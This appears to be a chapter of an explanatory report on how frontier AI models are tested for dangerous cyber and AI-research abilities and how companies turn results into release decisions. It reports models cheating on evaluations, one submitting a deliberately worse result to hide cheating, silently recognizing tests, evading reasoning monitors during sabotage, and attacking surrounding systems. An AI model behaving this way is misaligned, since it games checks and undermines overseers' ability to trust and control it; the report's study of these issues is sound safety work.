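AISI sorts these tasks by difficulty, from beginner to expert. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

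A model may find the flag by a route the testers didn't intend, so they need to check how it found the flag as well as whether it did. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI also uses short tasks like these to estimate a model's "time horizon". It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

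It's hard to say by how much they beat them, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. This is called saturation, when a model scores too high for the test to measure its ability. Anthropic had the same problem with Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. In each of ten attempts, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic used.

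Anthropic has responded by testing on real software. In one test, it gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and five attempts to turn each group into a working attack. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever group the model started from, so the 250 attempts provided less evidence than 250 independent tests would have. Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. But the test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, so an attack that worked there would not be enough on its own to take over someone's computer.

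A real attack usually involves many steps across several machines. To test whether a model can carry one out, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

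Counting steps is useful because it shows progress even when a model fails. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test network had no defenders fighting back and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

A failure can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview couldn't finish "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI later received a newer version of the model, which finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

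AISI then built harder ranges, and on December 1, 2026, it published results for the hardest, "Zero Energy". It has stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately include a way to break in, so the model had to find one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

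| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
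| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

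Zero Energy partly resolves the doubt AISI raised in April, since the Astra models broke into a network with stronger security. But one OpenAI model never solved Zero Energy and the next two, the Astra models, always did, so the success rate already can't show which Astra model is better or how much harder a network they could handle.

Other tests are still too hard for models to complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none at the highest level, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, perhaps because people set the difficulty levels, and a challenge that is hard for people may be easier for a model.

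### AI research

Testing whether a model can speed up AI research is harder, because the danger lies in the pace of a whole company's work. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it wants the threshold to give warning early in that process.

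Companies can score parts of this work. Anthropic gives models tasks such as speeding up a piece of code or improving a forecasting program, then compares the result with what a skilled person could do in a given time. On the code task, a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup.

These tests used to be useful for ruling out the danger, because a model that couldn't do short, well-defined research tasks was very unlikely to transform a research company. Mythos Preview and the models just before it do these tasks too well for that argument to work, and Anthropic now reports the scores only to compare models. Anthropic also caught Mythos Preview cheating in two new ways. In one task, the model moved the work outside the part that the test timed, and in another, it trained its forecasting program on the answers. Anthropic left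 those attempts out of the final scores.

The remaining skills are hard to score because there is no answer key for them. A researcher has to choose a promising problem, work for weeks on a vague assignment, and judge whether a surprising result is real. So Anthropic asks the people who work with the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

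Anthropic didn't discuss these answers with the staff who gave them. It suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had with the previous model. A company that questions only the high answers will tend to lower its estimate. Anthropic acknowledged a similar bias elsewhere. When employees said that the model had made a major research contribution, Anthropic investigated and found each contribution smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. But it had focused on the positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

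Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI help. The average answer was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to reach about fortyfold before the pace of progress doubled, because research also needs computing power to try out ideas, and extra effort brings diminishing returns.

The conclusion depends on this estimate, as a simple formula shows. Suppose that progress speeds up by a factor of U^e, where U is the gain in productivity and e measures how strongly progress responds to it. No test of the model can supply e. If a fortyfold gain is needed to double progress, then e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress and the model would reach the threshold.

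The other main source of evidence is the trend across models. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one ability score for each model, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability on the same scale. It then divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress, and if progress hasn't sped up, AI probably isn't accelerating it.

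With Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic drew the line between "earlier" and "recent". The range is wide partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model precisely. Still, progress had clearly sped up, so Anthropic could no longer use the trend to rule out the danger and had to explain the change some other way. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic called these accounts its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details were commercially sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers some additional information.

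Outside testers also gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that this would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. They also found that the model tested its ideas too little and was overconfident in its conclusions. The problem was unusually easy to check, so it suited AI better than much real research does.

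Anthropic based its final decision mainly on everyday experience with the model. The official in charge of its safety policy talked to employees, watched them work, and judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. As an example, Anthropic described how the model finished an optimization task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

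The trend also lags, because it reflects the help researchers got from older models while building Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's own effect on the pace of research will show up only in later models.

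## Drawing out a model's full ability, and what a failed test proves

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do that task, as long as it didn't cheat and hadn't already seen the answer in training. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools, too little time or too few attempts.

In an extreme example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent on SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity quiz, and 81.4 percent after the testers changed one setting. The quiz software had limited each answer to five tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 questions therefore produced error messages instead of answers. The model got 0.3 percent only because the grading program found some of the right letters in the error messages, according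 to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026).

Few people would take a score of 0.3 percent on a multiple-choice quiz at face value, since guessing does better. Smaller faults are harder to notice, because a model that scores 40 percent when it could have scored 60 just looks like a weaker model.

### How testers draw out ability

A model that refuses a task scores zero, as does one that can't do it, so testers often use a helpful-only version of the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that such a version should comply with every request it can help with. They found that some tests fell short of this. Meta, for example, said it had run some cyber tests "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests. Outside testers mostly worked with versions that still had their safeguards.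 At least some now have more access, since AISI could turn off the cyber safeguards when it tested the Astra models.

Removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. In one test, Mythos Preview had to complete a secret second task without a monitoring program detecting it. The helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. In its biology tests, Anthropic used both kinds of model and reported the higher score.

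Testers also give the model software to work with, such as a search tool, a place to run code, or a program that prompts it to check its work and continue. Researchers call this software a scaffold, and it can matter as much as the model. In the code-speedup task from the previous section, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that the first result would take a skilled human just under 8 hours and the second more than 40. With the experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 also did better than the newer Mythos Preview did with the standard one.

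That is only one task, but METR reported a similar pattern in 2024. On some tasks, the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The paper argues that a claim about a model's ability, without an account of how the testers drew it out, is a claim about a test setup.

Prompts are easier to change than scaffolds. Anthropic's testers look at failed attempts, work out what went wrong, and rewrite the instructions to address it. Small changes to a task can also change the result in unexpected ways. In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. Anthropic read a few of the attempts and suspected that Sonnet had picked out those two flaws as the most promising, failed to turn them into a working attack, and neglected the others. Once they were gone, it explored more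 widely. So the original test had understated Sonnet's ability by including easier targets.

Testers also decide how long the model can work, usually measured in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared a small token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added AISI's results from two sets of cyber tests. The models could use ten to a thousand times as many tokens as published tests usually allow, and on the five benchmarks they could also submit up to 999 answers in a single run. The larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate models' abilities more and more as they improve.

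AISI found that about 8 percent of its own short cyber tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI's time-horizon estimates, described in the previous section, allowed only 2.5 million tokens, so they probably understate what the models could do with a higher limit.

Testers can get some idea of how much ability they are missing by raising the token limit and watching how the score changes. Outside testers who ran Mythos Preview on cyber ranges said its performance was still improving at their token limit, and called their results a lower bound. But a model that runs out of tokens wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much higher limit hardly changed its success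 rate.

Further training may reveal abilities that no prompt can, but testers often leave it out. Anthropic didn't use task-specific training for most of its tests of whether Mythos Preview could act without anyone noticing. In the secret-task test, it concluded that if the model had substantially more ability, only such training would reveal it. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives further training as an example of what to do before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). That makes sense because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

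A company also has to choose which version of the model to test. It saves copies, called snapshots, at different points in training, and later training can weaken some skills while improving others. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score on each test. The highest of several scores is usually partly luck, which might have helped Mythos Preview score 0.81 on a task with a threshold of 0.80. For a safety test, it's probably better to overestimate a model's ability than to underestimate it.

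Most benchmarks report an average, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends running fewer tasks and letting people step in when an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server, blocks the model. This gives a less precise average but comes closer to showing the best the model can do.

### How many attempts are enough

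Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding each time it tries a task, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The table shows the chance for other cases.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
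|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Before Anthropic built its Firefox test, Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. If "several hundred" means 300, the success rate was about 0.7 percent, and a tester who stopped after 50 attempts would have had about a 72 percent chance of seeing no successes.

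The same formula shows why a modest success rate can be alarming. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of its first 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, an attacker who could try ten times would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming nobody noticed the failures.

Repeated attempts are most useful when a success is easy to recognize and failures have little consequence. A hacker often knows immediately whether an attack worked, and can easily run the model again. Someone trying to make a virus might get ten different protocols from a model, have no easy way to tell which one is right, and need weeks to test each. A 1 percent success rate is therefore more worrying in hacking than in biology. McFadyen and colleagues found that telling a model whether each answer was correct helped most on tasks where the model could use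 this feedback to guide its search.

Now suppose the model never succeeds. The usual way to set an upper limit on its success rate is to find the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. This means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and for all but small values of n the answer is close to:

p = 3/n

After 50 straight failures, the limit is about 6 percent, so the model might still succeed about once in every 17 attempts. For long tasks, testers can rarely run even 50 attempts. Ten straight failures on a cyber range would be consistent with a success rate as high as about 26 percent (the shortcut gives 30, which is slightly too high for so few attempts).

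A model that succeeds at a task once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, would fail all 50 attempts in a test about 95 percent of the time. If people tried the same task a million times after release, the model would succeed about 1,000 times. Testers would need around 3,000 straight failures to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the risk of rare events without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to produce a certain behavior, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The highest probability rose predictably as they added prompts, so they could forecast it for sets up to 1,000 times larger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording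 a prompt without changing its meaning can alter the probability of a harmful answer. A very low rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts, but estimates across many prompts can approximate the risk on new ones.

These two studies are mainly about propensity, but testers of ability face a similar problem with rare successes. Better statistics can't correct for a faulty test, though, because the formula allows for bad luck but assumes that the test worked. If someone had counted the 2,189 SecEval errors as failures, the formula would have put the upper limit at about 0.14 percent for a model that could score 81.4.

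### Lower and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A success shows the model can do at least that much. After a failure, testers have no principled way to tell whether they drew out everything the model could do, and somebody may later draw out more with a better prompt, scaffold or training method.

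Their main example is a test of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. In the original test, the model exploited only 5 percent of the flaws. Researchers on a project called Naptime then built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Even a cautious company that assumed the true figure was two or three times the measured one would have greatly underestimated it.

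A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, as Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would reveal it 80 percent of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 8 percent. If the test would reveal it only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 26 percent. Unfortunately, testers don't know how likely their test is to reveal the ability. Apollo, which tests AI models, says there is no principled way to measure "how hard we tried".

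The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a company needs to know what people will be able to do with a model after release, not the most it could ever do. The company can give its testers advantages that those people won't have. Testers can use a helpful-only version, train it further for the dangerous task, and spend far more on each attempt. If the testers still fail, an amateur with an ordinary account will probably fail too.

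Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle when the risk comes from human misuse, but they set demanding conditions. The testers must think of every route an attacker might take and be better than the attacker at using the model. The company must also keep the weights secure, because a thief could remove the refusals and train the model just as the testers did. If the company publishes the weights, the testers have almost no advantage. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a well-funded government with specialists. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing tests did not meet these conditions.

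The advantage also shrinks with time, because users can adopt methods invented after the model's release. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and the company says it will reassess its tests as methods improve. A new assessment may come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

The reply also doesn't cover harm that a model might cause by acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out. Testers would then get little assurance from being better than the likely attackers at eliciting abilities.

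### When a model passes everything

For several years, companies could justify releasing a model by pointing to what it failed to do. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls this the "safety-through-incompetence argument". It depends on tests that are hard enough for models to fail, and tests can quickly become too easy. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on its questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79 percent that human experts scored with internet access.

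A saturated test can't show the limit of a model's ability. Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench is strong evidence that it can do tasks like Cybench's, but it doesn't show how much harder a task would have to be before the model failed. Similarly, the longest of AISI's short cyber tasks would take an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the reliability of the strongest models AISI tests starts to drop.

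The system card for Mythos Preview says that the model saturates many of Anthropic's most concrete and objectively scored tests. Anthropic therefore relies more and more on judgment, including the trend estimates and staff reports described in the previous section. This makes its conclusions harder to verify, because an outsider can repeat a test but can't easily check an official's impression of how close a model is to replacing senior researchers.

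Anthropic also wrote that it had discovered "oversights late in our evaluation process". They had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of placing too much trust in monitoring that reads the model's written reasoning. Anthropic doesn't specify which oversights it meant, but two errors that it reports elsewhere in the card could have made models look less capable:

- A bug limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even if they could handle a million. On a long task, a model might then lose track of its earlier work. Anthropic repeated its tests of Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but said that the changes didn't affect its earlier conclusions.
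- The grading for Cybench had marked some successful answers as wrong. Anthropic corrected the results and warned that they might not match the figures it had published before.

The part about written reasoning probably refers to a different error, described in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In about 8 percent of the episodes in one stage of training, the software that rewards the model had access to the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to prevent this, because a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leaves things out. The company was uncertain how much this had affected Mythos Preview. It said that the errors in its processes didn't pose significant safety risks for this model, but that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

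Test errors can also make a model look more capable than it is, as when Mythos Preview cheated on research tasks. Anthropic's software checks every test record for cheating, refusals and technical faults, and people then review the highest-scoring attempts. A company that reviews surprising successes more carefully than disappointing failures will tend to catch errors that overstate the model's ability and miss those that understate it. In tests for dangerous capabilities, failures deserve at least as much attention as successes.

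### Models that hold back

Even good elicitation can produce a misleading score if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. To look for this, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 records from dangerous-capability tests and rate them for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or unhelpfulness. Researchers then reviewed the 20 records or parts of records that Sonnet flagged.

Testers found one case of possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview cheated on a research task, then deliberately submitted a worse result than it could have, because a nearly perfect one might look suspicious. Anthropic didn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to hide the cheating and the result was still well above the passing mark. In four other cases, the model scored lower because it decided not to cheat.

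One case in 1,000 is reassuring, but this kind of review can find sandbagging only if the model's writing shows some sign of it. Anthropic has also examined activity inside the model. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov's newsletter post about the system card, reports that in about 29 percent of test sessions this activity indicated that Mythos Preview had recognized the test without saying so. This doesn't show that the model held back in those sessions.

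Anthropic tried suppressing a model's internal activity associated with recognizing a test. The model then behaved modestly worse in some ways, such as following harmful instructions more often, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. The experiment measured how the model tends to behave, so it doesn't show whether the model's ability scores were too low.

Some of those scores were puzzling, because Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on two tests of skills that a model could use to avoid detection. Anthropic couldn't rule out sandbagging but thought it unlikely, partly because it expected a model planning something so subtle to reveal some of the plan in its reasoning. The training error somewhat weakens that argument. Anthropic was moderately confident that sandbagging hadn't undermined its tests of such skills, but less confident than it had been for earlier models.

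Testers might overcome sandbagging by training a model on examples of good performance until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for skills that people already have, such as exploiting known software flaws. It's less promising for skills beyond those of any human expert, because nobody could supply the examples.

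## How test results lead to a release decision

Test scores rarely settle whether a company should release a model, so somebody has to weigh them and accept the remaining risk. At OpenAI the chief executive does this, while at Anthropic the chief executive shares the job with the official in charge of safety policy. Since February 2026, the two companies have also differed in what they must do after a worrying result.

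### OpenAI: set safeguards at each threshold

OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any context needed to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who also approve the threat models.

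The group uses judgment as well as the scores. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or call for a "deep dive" first, such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen and the safeguard against each, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

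The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. The same person appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions.

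OpenAI's chief executive picks the group that advises on releases and can ignore its advice, so it is a weak check on a decision to release a model. But OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

OpenAI's own rules require adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs these safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The one exception is that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

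### Anthropic: an overall judgment of risk

Anthropic used a similar design from September 2023 until February 2026. It matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards and said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. People took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of its policy.

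*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes other commitments that Anthropic gave up. Anthropic no longer commits on its own to security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights, and now only recommends it for the whole industry. It also removed a lower threshold for automated research. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That threshold might have mattered as early as April, when one person in Anthropic's staff survey thought Mythos Preview could already do roughly the work of an entry-level researcher.

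Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

The main new element in version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In it, Anthropic explains how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, judges the overall risk, and gives its reasons for going ahead. When it releases a new model between reports, it must explain what has changed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

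The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by saying that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for the new policy was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain results made a weak case for action.

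Another reason was that one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to a RAND report on protecting model weights that Anthropic cited, the highest security level is "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic also argued in the policy that if it paused while others didn't, less careful companies could take the lead. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic also argued the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

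Mowshowitz objected that nothing in the new policy stops a release. For the most serious dangers, Anthropic recommends that companies make a "strong argument" that they have the risk under control, but Anthropic would judge its own argument. He wrote that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He also feared that Anthropic would lose the practical ability to pause, because it no longer has to be ready to do so. He found no clear rule for the situation he considered most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

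Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave a promise in its policy that it wouldn't keep. But they also pointed out that an actual pause would have alarmed people in a way that a Risk Report can't, even if Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable in it. Anthropic also mostly assesses its own work, because outside review of the reports is mandatory only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount of text.

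The results of Anthropic's biology and research tests strongly support its point about ambiguity. But an overall judgment has to use the same ambiguous evidence, so the new design doesn't make the conclusion more certain. Outsiders can now read more of Anthropic's reasoning but have fewer fixed promises to compare it with.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI made such a promise about its Critical threshold in 2025, and in August 2026 it had to apply that promise for the first time. A model reaches Critical for cyberattack if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

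On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

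OpenAI was already being more careful because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. It had paused certain training runs for two weeks after the break-in, including some of Astra's.

OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Astra scored 100 percent, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

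Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. This required some judgment because the threshold refers to "many" systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that Astra therefore fell short, but it chose the more cautious reading.

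It was less strict about what had to happen next, as a comparison with its 2025 framework shows:

| What OpenAI planned in 2025 | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite in August, but assessed and released Astra under the 2025 version |
| At Critical, halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused some work, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and held back its largest training run until August 28 |
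| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Added stronger isolation, encryption and monitoring for work with Astra |
| Publish test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Published updates in August and September, and a system card with the release |

OpenAI therefore slowed development but did not halt it. Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule took effect. In August, OpenAI knew only that Astra might be at Critical, and by the time it confirmed this, it had safeguards that it considered sufficient. If the rule took effect only on confirmation, OpenAI did not break it. But a model is just as dangerous before the company finishes assessing it, so a stricter rule would apply as soon as the company can't rule the danger out.

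OpenAI's framework set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. It gives detailed examples of safeguards for High, but for Critical it only requires the company to specify some. OpenAI had to decide what was enough while building the model it wanted to release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work. Anthropic had made a similar choice with Mythos Preview in April. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses.

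The safeguards had to deal with both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions by itself. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent. But if each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have about an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Because refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches accounts for signs of abuse.

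OpenAI imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident to test whether Astra would break into systems on its own initiative. It gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

But OpenAI also relies on programs that read a model's written reasoning and stop suspicious activity, and Astra is harder for them to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes get past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI had mostly told the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. Still, the monitors are less likely to catch Astra if it misbehaves, so safety depends more on it behaving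 well.

### Biology judgments in 2026

Anthropic's decisions about biological risk in 2026 have increasingly depended on whether a model reaches its higher threshold, for novel weapons. By September it was treating several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons, so they needed the corresponding safeguards whether or not they reached the higher one.

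In June, Anthropic called the novel-weapons question "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a run of models that each fall a little short is reassuring only if the next one improves by a similar amount. If it improves much more, the company may find out only after building it and have little time to prepare new safeguards.

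The tests have also changed more slowly than the models. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run larger trials with people, and have independent experts assess the risk.

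### Use inside the company before release

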